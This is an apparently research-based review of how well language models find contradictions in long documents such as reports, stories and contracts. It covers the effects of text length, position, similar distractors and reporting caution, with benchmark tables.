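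The researchers also ran GPT-5 on 50 computational linguistics papers. Of the 196 reports it made beyond the errors the researchers already knew about, 136 (69%) identified real inconsistencies that the papers' writers had missed. In one table, for example, an F1 score was higher than both the precision and the recall, which is impossible because F1 always lies between the two. None of the errors changed a paper's conclusions.

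In the graded sample, GPT-5 flagged an average of 1.7 possible inconsistencies per labour report and 4.0 per bond disclosure. About 65% were real in both cases, which comes to 1.1 per labour report and 2.6 per bond disclosure. GPT-5 therefore found more real inconsistencies per document in the longer bond disclosures, even though it found the planted one less often.

This pattern could arise if the model stops searching after finding a few errors. If a document contains four equally noticeable errors, one of them planted, a model that reports four of them will include the planted one. If the document contains ten such errors and the model still reports only four, its chance of including the planted one is 40%. Recall would then fall in long documents even if each error were as easy to recognise as before. An auditor would still be left with six unreported errors.

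Models did far worse on errors that analysts had found in 45 published financial reports. Most of these errors involve sums over long tables. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest recall, at 11% (five of the 45), compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for GPT-5. The texts averaged 48,000 tokens and were shorter than the quarterly filings, where GPT-5's recall was 73%.

Length therefore can't explain this failure. A more likely reason is the amount of evidence needed to find each error. The experts marked an average of 19 passages per error in these reports, compared with five in the main benchmark. To find a wrong total, a model has to identify every figure in a column and add them correctly. The errors had also survived the companies' own checks, so they may be harder to notice than planted ones.

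Results were better for errors that scientists had found and corrected in their own papers. The researchers gave GPT-5 the uncorrected versions of 25 computational linguistics papers, averaging 20,000 tokens, and it found the known error in 12. These errors may be easier to detect than most, since the writers had found them.

### Plot holes in longer stories

Stories can contain a different kind of contradiction, which often depends on what a reader can infer about the characters and their world. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) studies one type of plot hole, in which an event contradicts a fact established earlier in the story.

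To create a contradiction, the researchers had a model divide a story into three acts and pick a fact from the first. A model then rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the ending no longer fitted the beginning. They kept only stories in which human readers confirmed the contradiction.

Their main set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A second set has 97 flawed stories and 103 originals, averaging 2,703 words. The researchers scored the models in two ways. Accuracy is the share of stories for which a model correctly identified whether there was a plot hole. For flawed stories, the stricter score also requires the model to identify at least one sentence that contains the error and at least one that the error contradicts.

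| Model | Accuracy, shorter stories | Accuracy, longer stories | Strict score, shorter stories | Strict score, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% | 67% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 73% | 54% | 66% | 37% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 56% | 58% | 42% |
| Always answering "no plot hole" | 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

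On the shorter stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the accuracy of nine English students, who each judged part of a 50-story sample. On the longer stories, its strict score was well below the score for always answering "no plot hole". It must have wrongly flagged many stories that had no plot hole, because a model that flags none of them scores at least 51%.

The difference between the two scores also shows how often the model correctly answered "yes" without identifying the right sentences. On the shorter stories, its accuracy was nine points higher than its strict score. Since half of the stories in the set are flawed, this corresponds to about 18% of the flawed stories. On the longer stories, the difference was 21 points, or about 43% of the flawed stories.

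The two sets differ in more than length. The longer stories are all fairy tales from a different collection, while the shorter ones also include myths, legends and historical fiction. A single researcher checked two thirds of the longer set, while at least three readers checked each flawed story in the shorter set. The distance between the original fact and the contradiction also tends to grow with length, because the fact is always in the first act and the contradiction comes later.

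The drop is also too steep to match the results from FIND. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strict score fell by 32 points on the longer stories, which have about 2,000 extra words, or roughly 2,600 tokens. Even at the steepest rate that Lovering and colleagues estimated for any model, that many extra tokens would lower the score by about one point. Length also made little difference in *CONTRADOC*, across documents of up to 2,200 tokens. Recall evidently doesn't fall by a fixed amount per token. In a story, each added event gives the model more to keep track of and more chances to mistake something harmless for a plot hole. Ahuja and colleagues found, for instance, that models treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency.

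All of these models are old, and the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 on FIND suggests that newer ones would do better on the longer stories too.

### Contracts and texts of up to 256,000 tokens

As in FIND, detection was worse in longer texts in a small test on contracts. In *ContraVis*, Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. A model that received the contract text found three in each of the two shorter contracts (15 and 31 pages), but only one in each of the two longer ones (47 and 55 pages), or six out of ten compared with two out of ten. With so few contradictions, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

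In the same experiment, when Sante and colleagues showed the model related paragraphs together, it found three of the five contradictions in the 47-page contract and four in the 55-page one. The model could therefore recognise most of the contradictions in the longer contracts, and its difficulty seems to have been in bringing the relevant paragraphs together.

Length affects some tasks more than others. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 25 tasks with real documents in English and Chinese, at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most models did worse as the documents got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell only from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. On FIND, it lost 2.6 points for every 10,000 tokens, a rate that would have lowered its *LongBench Pro* score by about 64 points.

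One of the 25 tasks is to find contradictory passages anywhere in a document, but it contributes only ten documents at each length, so it has little effect on that average. Many of the other tasks tell the model what to look for, as a targeted check does. The choice of questions may also have reduced the differences between lengths. The researchers favoured questions that at least one of five strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered incorrectly. Applying that filter at every length would remove many of the easy questions about short documents.

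Every model in the comparison scored 7 to 11 points lower when it had to combine evidence from across the whole document than when the answer depended on one part of it. The group of tasks that includes finding contradictions was among the hardest, with an average score below 49.

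## Are contradictions in the middle of a text missed more often?

Contradictions in the middle of a text may be missed more often, but nobody seems to have tested this directly in long texts. Most experiments on position hide one fact in a text and then ask for it, which is more like checking for a specific contradiction than searching for any contradiction. A contradiction also involves two passages, each with its own position. The results for single facts still matter, because a model that overlooks one of the passages can't compare it with the other.

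### From "lost in the middle" to a moving weak spot

The best-known finding comes from a 2023 paper in which Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions about sets of documents. The models did best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end, and worst when it was in the middle. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern "lost in the middle", after the paper's title. The texts had at most about 6,000 tokens, or ten pages of the warranty contract.

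Later studies had mixed results, and some that used much longer texts found no dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the result depends on how full the context window is. The window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

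Each test used a short passage with a few linked facts, such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie." The researchers put the passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the model's context window. The model then answered a yes-or-no question. Some questions repeated a fact from the passage ("Is Julie younger than Julian?"), while others required combining two facts ("Is Samantha younger than Julian?").

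To measure the dip, they compared the accuracy at the three positions:

dip = (beginning − middle) + (end − middle).

The dip is zero unless the model scores lower in the middle than at both ends. A model that scores 90% at the beginning, 70% in the middle and 95% at the end has a dip of 20 + 25 = 45 points.

The dip in accuracy for passages in the middle was largest when the text filled up to half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or lower, while accuracy at the end held up. The U-shaped pattern disappeared, and accuracy was higher the closer the passage was to the end. When the text filled the whole window of Llama 3 70B, the model reasoned best about passages at the end, then those in the middle, and worst about those at the beginning.

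The same contract could therefore have different weak spots in different models. Its 120,000 tokens take up over 90% of a 128,000-token window, so the weak spot would be the opening pages, including the 24-month clause on page 3. The contract takes up only 12% of a million-token window, so the weak spot there would be the middle. The second prediction is uncertain because Veseli and colleagues didn't test a model with a window that large.

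They also found that position matters mainly for locating the facts. When a model answered the simple question correctly, it got 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions right, and its accuracy varied much less with position. When it got the simple question wrong, its reasoning accuracy was 35% to 52%, about chance for yes-or-no questions.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also states that large models usually do better at the end of natural text than at the beginning. It cites research in which the U shape persisted when models had to combine several facts. That task is closer to detecting a contradiction, although combining facts that agree differs from noticing that facts conflict.

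Other tests did not find the lowest accuracy in the middle. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answered questions using retrieved material that included images. Accuracy was 45.2% when the relevant item came first, 32.3% in the middle and 28.6% last. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable effect of position when instructions were placed at five different points in the files that guide coding agents, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

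Some models seem to retrieve simple facts almost equally well from any position in a text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted a paragraph of invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. They tested ten positions at each of ten text lengths, up to each model's limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced nearly all the facts from every position, and Gemini did so in texts of up to a million tokens. ChatGPT-5-mini dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly in the middle. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the clearest U-shaped accuracy curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

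### When the surrounding text looks similar

A position effect can depend on what surrounds the relevant passage. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a context of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The surrounding text was other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without answers, or prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

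With 64,000 tokens of worked problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems placed at the end but only 8% of those in the middle. With ordinary prose of the same length, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, solved 30 percentage points fewer problems in the middle even when the surrounding text was prose unrelated to maths.

The first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested apparently often confused the target problem with its neighbours. In the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because many answers are small whole numbers, but coincidences should be about as common at either position.

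Four newer models coped better with worked problems. At 64,000 tokens, three of them scored within four points of their result at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32 points. All four did worse in the middle when the other problems had no answers, even at 8,000 tokens:

| Model | Problem at the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
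| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |

The last column gives accuracy when the researchers left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Repeating the problem in the middle usually helped less, so the benefit doesn't come from repetition alone. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers tried the copy at the end on four of the older models. Two recovered almost completely, while the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

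An auditor who already suspects the 12-month clause could copy it to the end of the contract in the same way. This doesn't work in an open search, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which clause to copy.

Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself within a context full of other unanswered problems, so a model may fail to identify which one to solve. The researchers acknowledge that their results may reflect interference from these distractors more than position. A warranty clause in the middle of a contract might be confused with similar clauses in the same way, but someone who asks a model to find contradictions doesn't place that request in the middle of the contract.

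They also examined 11 widely used long-context tests and found none that controlled position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a model reasons equally well about every part of a text.

### Contradictions that rest on a single sentence

The 12-month clause may be a single 20-token sentence in a 120,000-token contract. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) found that short passages are harder for models to find than long ones, and that their position matters more.

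The researchers used questions from biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics, and prepared three versions of the passage containing the answer to each question. The small version contained just enough to answer the question. The medium and large versions added more relevant material, such as the rest of the paragraph and neighbouring paragraphs. They then placed one version at various points among distractors, which were on a related topic or of a similar kind but didn't contain the answer. The distractors typically totalled about 20,000 tokens.

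All seven models did better with larger passages. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 48% with the small passage, 62% with the medium one and 73% with the large one. Without distractors, it scored 96% with both the small and the large passage. The small passage therefore contained enough information, but the model often failed to use it when distractors were present.

Position also mattered more when the passage was small. Gemini's accuracy with the small passage fell from 94% at the start of the context to 33% near the end, but with the large passage it fell only from 84% to 65%. Accuracy was higher for early text, with no special dip in the middle. This conflicts with Veseli and colleagues, who found an advantage for late text in nearly full windows.

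Repetition may contribute to the improvement, along with length. In Bianchi and colleagues' biomedical example, the large passage gives a gene's location in database rows and then again in a sentence. A model has more chances to detect a fact that appears several times.

Many planted contradictions consist of one altered sentence, with no such repetition. If the finding carries over, these are among the contradictions for which position matters most. Position would matter less for a 12-month warranty that took up a whole page of a contract, with examples and a table of deadlines. However, the questions in this experiment specified what to look for, so the figures can't be used to predict how often models would miss a single clause without that guidance.

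### What usually stands in the middle

The middle of a document often differs in content from its ends, because introductions and conclusions summarise while details tend to come in between. In a test, the effect of this difference can look like an effect of position.

*SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 generated reports, which averaged 51 pages and 17 charts. The models received images of the pages and answered questions about the charts. The table shows the share of correct answers for charts in each third of the report.

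| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 72% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 122B | 82% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 67% | 58% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| InternVL3 78B | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 34% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17% | 14% | 19% |

Five of the eight models did worst in the middle third. Most of the differences are small, and with around 200 questions per third, Gemini's seven-point drop could be chance. Qwen3.5-VL's 18-point drop is too large to be chance. But Verma and colleagues sorted their questions by where the charts were and didn't move the same chart from one third to another, so charts in the middle may have been harder to read for other reasons.

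*MGAL* (2026) shows that content can reverse the pattern. Models were least accurate in the middle of a document on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to choose the sentence that belonged in a gap. One explanation is that opening and closing sentences often have a similar summarising style, which makes them easy to confuse, while sentences in the middle contain concrete facts that link them to the surrounding text.

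A contradiction between two precise deadlines in the middle of a contract could be easier to find than one between general promises in the introduction and the closing statement, because precise terms are easier to compare wherever they appear.

### Two statements have two positions

Two statements that are almost a whole text apart must be near its two ends, where many models use text best. Statements that are close together can also be in the middle. Comparing far pairs with close ones may therefore make distance seem to help detection, even if distance itself has no effect.

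Suppose, as an illustration with made-up figures, that a model uses a statement 95% of the time if it is near either end of a text and 75% of the time if it is in the middle. Suppose also that whether the model uses one statement doesn't depend on whether it uses the other. The chance that it uses both is then the product of the two:

- For a far pair at the two ends, it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.
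- For a close pair in the middle, it is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

The far pair's 34-point advantage comes entirely from position, since a close pair at the beginning or end of the text would do just as well. If an experimenter placed close pairs at random and the two favoured regions made up 40% of the text, the model would have both statements available for about 70% of these pairs (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 56%). Distance would still appear to increase availability by 20 points.

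The misleading result depends on the shape of the position effect. The next table adds two patterns in which the model uses text better towards one end. In all three patterns, distance itself has no effect.

| Use of a statement at the start, middle and end | Far pair | Close pair at the start | Close pair in the middle | Close pair at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75%, 95% (U shape) | 90% | 90% | 56% | 90% |
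| 75%, 85%, 95% (better towards the end) | 71% | 56% | 72% | 90% |
| 95%, 85%, 75% (better towards the start) | 71% | 90% | 72% | 56% |

In the second row, distance would appear to lower detection by 19 points if far pairs were compared with close pairs at the end, but to raise it by 15 points if they were compared with close pairs at the start.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong for close pairs. A model that overlooks one clause in the middle of a contract may well overlook the next one too. In the extreme case, where it always uses both neighbouring clauses or neither, the figure for the close pair in the middle would rise from 56% to 75%, still well below the 90% for the far pair.

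To find the contradiction, the model must also connect the two statements, not just use both. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's second experiment suggests that this step can fail. They scattered ten facts through texts that filled each model's context window. ChatGPT-5-mini answered all ten questions about the facts when most of them were near the two ends, but none when they clustered in the middle, which fits the illustration.

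The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku fit this less well. With the facts near the two ends, it correctly answered at most 20% of the questions that required an inference, compared with an average of 48% when all the facts were in one paragraph of a text of the same length. Scattering the facts may therefore lower accuracy even when they are in favourable positions. However, each result for scattered facts comes from a single short quiz, and none of the questions involved finding a contradiction.

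The link between distance and position may also have affected some of the experiments on contradictions. Gokul and colleagues found no general drop in detection when conflicting documents were farther apart. But documents that are far apart have to be closer to the two ends of the set than most pairs that are close together, so their position could have hidden such a drop.

Tests that vary text length have a similar problem. Adding 100 pages to the end of the warranty contract moves the 12-month clause from 90% to 60% of the way through. With the U-shaped figures above, the chance that a model uses both clauses would fall from 90% to 71%, even though the clauses are no farther apart.

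### Tests with planted errors

No published experiment seems to have moved the same planted contradiction through a long text while keeping everything else constant. Wan and Chen came closest by varying the position of the earlier statement in their long stories. But their judge reported every contradiction, so the test was too easy to show any effect of position. They also never put both statements in the middle.

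In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing detection by position. They planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese and a few thousand words long. About 27% were reasoning errors, such as conflicting clauses, inconsistent figures or a submission deadline that falls after the opening of the bids. Many of the others, such as the date 31 April, involve no contradiction within the text.

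The researchers divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an end. Six of the nine models they compared scored lowest in the middle. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest in the middle, with 11.1 there and less than 4 at the beginning and the end. GPT-4o mini scored zero at the beginning and in the middle.

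He and colleagues conclude that errors in the middle are the hardest to identify. This is weak evidence about contradictions, because the scores combine all types of error and the researchers compared different errors at different positions. They deliberately created some errors from paragraphs far apart, such as the first and the last, but don't explain which part of the document such an error counts towards. The scores also can't be ordinary recall over the full benchmark, because Qwen3-14B's overall recall of 37.5% is higher than its score in any of the three parts.

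FIND can't answer this question either. The evidence for its planted inconsistencies is on average about 30% of the way through a document, and Lovering and colleagues didn't vary its position experimentally.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues studied model-written stories with contradictions that nobody had planted. The original fact usually appeared 15% to 30% of the way through a story, and the statement that contradicted it at 40% to 60%. Many of these contradictions therefore have at least one statement near the middle, but these figures can't show where the automatic checker missed the most contradictions.

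*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) moved a review that disagreed with nine others through every position and found that it influenced a model's answer more when it came first or last than in the middle. This does not show whether the model detected the contradiction, because a model can be swayed by a review without noticing that it conflicts with the rest.

Position is easier to isolate than distance. An experimenter can keep the two warranty clauses next to each other and move the pair through the contract, so that only their position changes. Repeating the test with the contract in a small and a large context window would show whether the position where models do worst shifts with the window size, as Veseli and colleagues found for single passages.

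## Is the difficulty in finding the statements, comparing them or reporting the conflict?

To report the warranty contradiction, a model has to find the two clauses in the contract, recognise that a 24-month and a 12-month warranty can't both apply, and include the conflict in its answer. Distance and position seem most likely to affect the first step. If a model mostly fails to compare the clauses or report the conflict, moving the clauses closer together won't help much.

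Suppose a model finds both clauses 80% of the time, recognises the conflict in 90% of those cases, and reports half of the conflicts it recognises. Its recall is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. Always finding both clauses would alone raise recall only to 45%, while reporting every recognised conflict would alone raise it to 72%.

No study seems to have measured all three steps on the same contradictions in a long text. The evidence comes from tests that make one of the steps easier or harder.

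### Finding sentences among similar ones

Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, designed a test in which finding the evidence gets harder while the logic stays the same. A program generates simple English sentences, each paired with a translation into formal logic. A model receives the resulting text and a claim that conflicts with it, and has to name the lines responsible. The paper's smallest example has three lines:

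- Line 1: Everyone who is happy is rich.
- Line 2: Mary is happy.
- Line 3: Nina is rich.
- Claim: Mary is not rich.

Lines 1 and 2 together imply that Mary is rich, which contradicts the claim. Line 3 is a distractor that shares the word "rich" with the claim but concerns someone else.

Sileo used a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, to make sure that each example has exactly one correct answer. The prover finds a proof of the contradiction and lists the lines it used. Sileo then removed those lines one at a time and ran the prover again. Both lines are necessary here, because the contradiction disappears without line 1, which connects happiness with wealth, and without line 2, which establishes that Mary is happy. If the text also contained "Mary is rich", the contradiction would survive the removal of line 1 and there would be two correct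 answers, so Sileo would discard the example.

The text must also be consistent apart from the claim, or a model could name a real contradiction that isn't the intended one. Random sentences about the same people soon conflict. Sileo therefore started with sets of 32 sentences and merged them in pairs, removing sentences from each merged set until the prover found no contradiction. Repeated merging produced texts of more than 2,000 sentences.

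For the shorter versions, Sileo kept the necessary lines and a random selection of the distractors. The texts range from 8 to 2,048 sentences, but the proof is the same at every length. The longest texts have about 25,000 tokens, about as many as 42 pages of the warranty contract. In a second set of texts, sentences from essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham replaced the generated distractors.

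The test covered several models from 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. All could retrieve a single fact almost perfectly from at least 32,000 tokens of unrelated text. Among similar distractors, their performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences, or about 1,600 tokens. They did much better among the essay sentences, even when only one line contradicted the claim. Both versions put the same number of sentences around that line, so the gap comes mainly from the content of those sentences rather than distance.

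When the contradiction depended on two lines, no model scored above 20% in texts of 1,024 sentences. The score is the number of correct lines a model named, divided by the number of distinct lines in its answer and the correct answer combined. A model that names one correct line and one wrong one scores 33%, because one of the three lines is in both answers. If the models always named two lines, as the prompt required, an average below 20% means that over 40% of their answers contained neither correct line.

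The three-line example suggests why two-line contradictions are so much harder. Line 1 doesn't mention Mary, and line 2 doesn't mention being rich, so each resembles the claim only in part. In a text of 1,024 sentences about the same people, many other lines resemble the claim just as much.

Sileo also hid the claim at a random place in the text and asked which lines contradicted each other. This is closer to an open search, although the prompt still revealed that a contradiction existed and how many lines to name. The task became much harder, as one would expect, because the model had to search pairs of lines instead of single lines.

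The number of similar sentences can't be the whole explanation, because the task was still hard with essay sentences as filler, where the hidden claim and the line that contradicted it should have stood out. The models seem to have depended heavily on being told in the prompt what to look for.

### How attention divides among similar passages

The way attention works offers a possible explanation for the effect of similar distractors. When a model processes a token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of the relevant passage as

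share = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^t over all other passages),

where s is the score of the relevant passage and t is the score of each other passage. Because the formula uses exponentials, a few close competitors can matter more than a great deal of unrelated text. Suppose the 24-month clause has a score of 8. If the rest of the contract consists of 1,000 unrelated passages with a score of 0, the clause gets 75% of the attention. If it consists of just ten similar clauses with a score of 7, the clause gets 21%.

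More distractors also make it more likely that one will score higher than the relevant passage. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) develops this argument mathematically.

Liu tested the idea by asking five small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to retrieve a number from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When the surrounding text was unrelated, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right at least 96% of the time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the surrounding text consisted of other sentences about secret codes, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the share of attention on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the models' probability for the right answer fell, while length explained 2% to 8%.

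Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. These sentences contradict the original one, so the question no longer has a single right answer. With one conflicting code in the text, even a perfect reader could pick the expected one only half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the models overlooked the original sentence. They also had no way to report the conflict, because Liu measured only the probability they gave to the expected code.

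When the text gave only one code for the key, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% in texts of up to 2,048 tokens, even though the filler had the same format as the relevant sentence. Sileo's models were failing at similar lengths. One likely reason for the difference is that the word "river" identifies the right sentence in Liu's test, while the names in Sileo's texts recur in many lines.

Liu's results are correlational, since the study did not change the models' attention to see whether their answers changed. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) comes closer to showing a cause. Attention to the relevant text and accuracy both fell sharply as the context grew, and training the model further at the time of use improved both, though the extra training could also have raised accuracy in other ways.

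In most language models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When a model processes the 24-month clause on page 3, it hasn't reached the 12-month clause, so its internal representation of page 3 can't reflect the conflict. The model can first connect the two clauses on page 180, where it has to divide its attention between the 24-month clause and every other clause about warranties. It has another opportunity when it writes its answer, because it can then draw on both clauses. If the request to look for contradictions comes after the contract, the model's representations of the two clauses can't reflect that request.

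The evidence is mixed on whether the order of the statements matters. Islam and colleagues put the contradicting statement either before or after their chain of if-then rules, with 20 prompts for each order. Four of five small reasoning models gave the expected answer more often when the contradicting statement came last. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, did so 90% of the time, compared with 55% when it came first. Of three larger reasoning models, two did better when it came first, and the third did about equally well in both orders.

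### Locating a fact without using it

A model can also encode where a fact is and still give the wrong answer. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave small models a list of 100 random keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the right pair's position in the list from the model's internal state. A probe on at least one layer could always locate the pair almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or suggested that the list didn't contain the answer.

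In a second task, the models answered questions using 30 documents. The probes again did better than the models' own answers. In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the models answered less accurately when the location became readable only in later layers.

A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, so these results don't show exactly where the process broke down. Lu and colleagues also tested single facts, not contradictions. A model might encode the location of both warranty clauses and still not compare them.

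### Comparing statements

Many of the wrong lines that models chose in the preprint *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) shared wording with the right ones but didn't contradict the claim. In one example, the claim was that Marvin is a formal European. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose a line about Marvin and Michelle hating each other, while the correct line described Marvin as neither curious nor formal.

Sileo suggests that models struggle to tell similar wording from logical conflict when there are many distractors, which would be a failure of comparison. But the prompt required the model to name a line, so if Gemini never found the correct one, it may have chosen another that mentioned Marvin.

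The results for short texts suggest that models have more difficulty finding the statements than comparing them. According to the preprint, most models solve the task very well with 32 lines, so they can recognise these conflicts when there is less to search. Gemini also sometimes chose lines that had little to do with the claim. For example, when the claim was that David and Christopher hate each other, it chose a line stating that Kathleen is Tamara's sibling.

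In another example, the claim was that Donald is a sibling of Michael. Two lines together contradicted it. One stated that Michael enjoys trail running, and the other that he is either Donald's sibling or enjoys trail running, but not both. Gemini named only the first line, which doesn't conflict with the claim on its own, and added an essay sentence about teaching students to write.

Comparison can fail even when there is little text to search. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory statements about how objects were arranged on a fictional map. The models could either infer how two objects were related or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in 99%. GPT-4o's failures must mostly have come from not working out the conflict or not reporting it.

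A longer text might also make it harder for a model to reason about statements it has found. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%.

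Mistral 7B did better when it first copied out the relevant information and then solved the problem from the copy alone. On school maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could locate the information and do the maths, but often failed when it had to do both within one long context.

Larger commercial models were usually less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens as filler, GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice problems and seven on the maths problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the maths problems. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems but no more than six on any of the other three tasks.

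To rule out distraction altogether, Du and colleagues blocked two small models from attending to the filler. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

Liu disputes that conclusion because blocking the filler leaves a large gap in the tokens' position numbers, and models aren't trained on such gaps. In Liu's retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of filler, blocking the filler lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving it visible didn't lower accuracy at all. Blank filler may also cause problems. On multiple-choice problems with a context of 4,096 tokens, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral filler lowered it only to 57.5%.

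Neither study tested whether models can find contradictions, and the two studies don't show whether a model that has found both warranty clauses would compare them less reliably in a longer contract. Liu's strongest results are for looking up a number, which takes less reasoning than most of the tasks Du and colleagues used.

### Caution in reporting

GPT-4's results on *CONTRADOC* show how much the request itself can affect detection. Li and colleagues tested it on the same 449 contradictory documents in several ways:

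| Task | What counted as a success | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer whether the document contradicts itself | Answering "yes" | 8.0% |
| Answer the same question and quote evidence | Answering "yes" and quoting the planted sentence | 35.6% |
| List the five most suspicious sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | Including the planted sentence | 70.2% |
| Find the sentence that contradicts a given one | Finding the other sentence | 77.2% |

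GPT-4 found 70.2% of the contradictions in one task but reported only 8.0% when asked for a yes or no answer. The documents and the distances within them were the same in both tasks, so distance can't explain the difference. GPT-4 could evidently locate many contradictions that it didn't report in the yes-or-no task.

When asked for evidence, GPT-4 reported a contradiction in 39% of the contradictory documents, compared with 8% when it only had to answer yes or no, and 93% of those reports included the right sentence. But it also wrongly flagged about 5% of the 442 clean documents, up from roughly one document. One would expect both increases if asking for evidence lowered the model's threshold for reporting a contradiction.

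The percentages in the table are only roughly comparable. When GPT-4 had to judge the document first, Li and colleagues considered only two quoted sentences. In the next task it could list five, which makes a correct guess by chance more likely. It could also succeed by picking a sentence that merely looked out of place.

The number of sentences allowed doesn't explain the whole difference. When GPT-4's list included the planted sentence, that sentence's average position was 1.79, so it must have been first or second at least 60% of the time. If Li and colleagues had counted only the top two sentences, GPT-4 would still have located at least 42% of the contradictions. This is more than the 35.6% it located when it had to judge the document first, and five times as many as it reported with a plain "yes".

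Caution about reporting a conflict probably explains little of GPT-4's failure in the last task, because the model was told that a contradiction existed and was given one of the two sentences. In the 23% of cases where it failed, it more likely had trouble finding the other sentence or comparing the two. Some of these cases may also be scoring errors, because a planted sentence can conflict with several places in a document.

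Newer models are not always as cautious. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, GPT-4o answered "yes" for 76% of the contradictory documents in the same dataset, but also for 40% of the clean ones. That 36-point difference is hardly more than the 34 points for GPT-4 when GPT-4 had to give evidence, so much of GPT-4o's higher recall seems to come from answering "yes" more readily. GPT-4o located 54% of the planted sentences, although it could quote any number of sentences.

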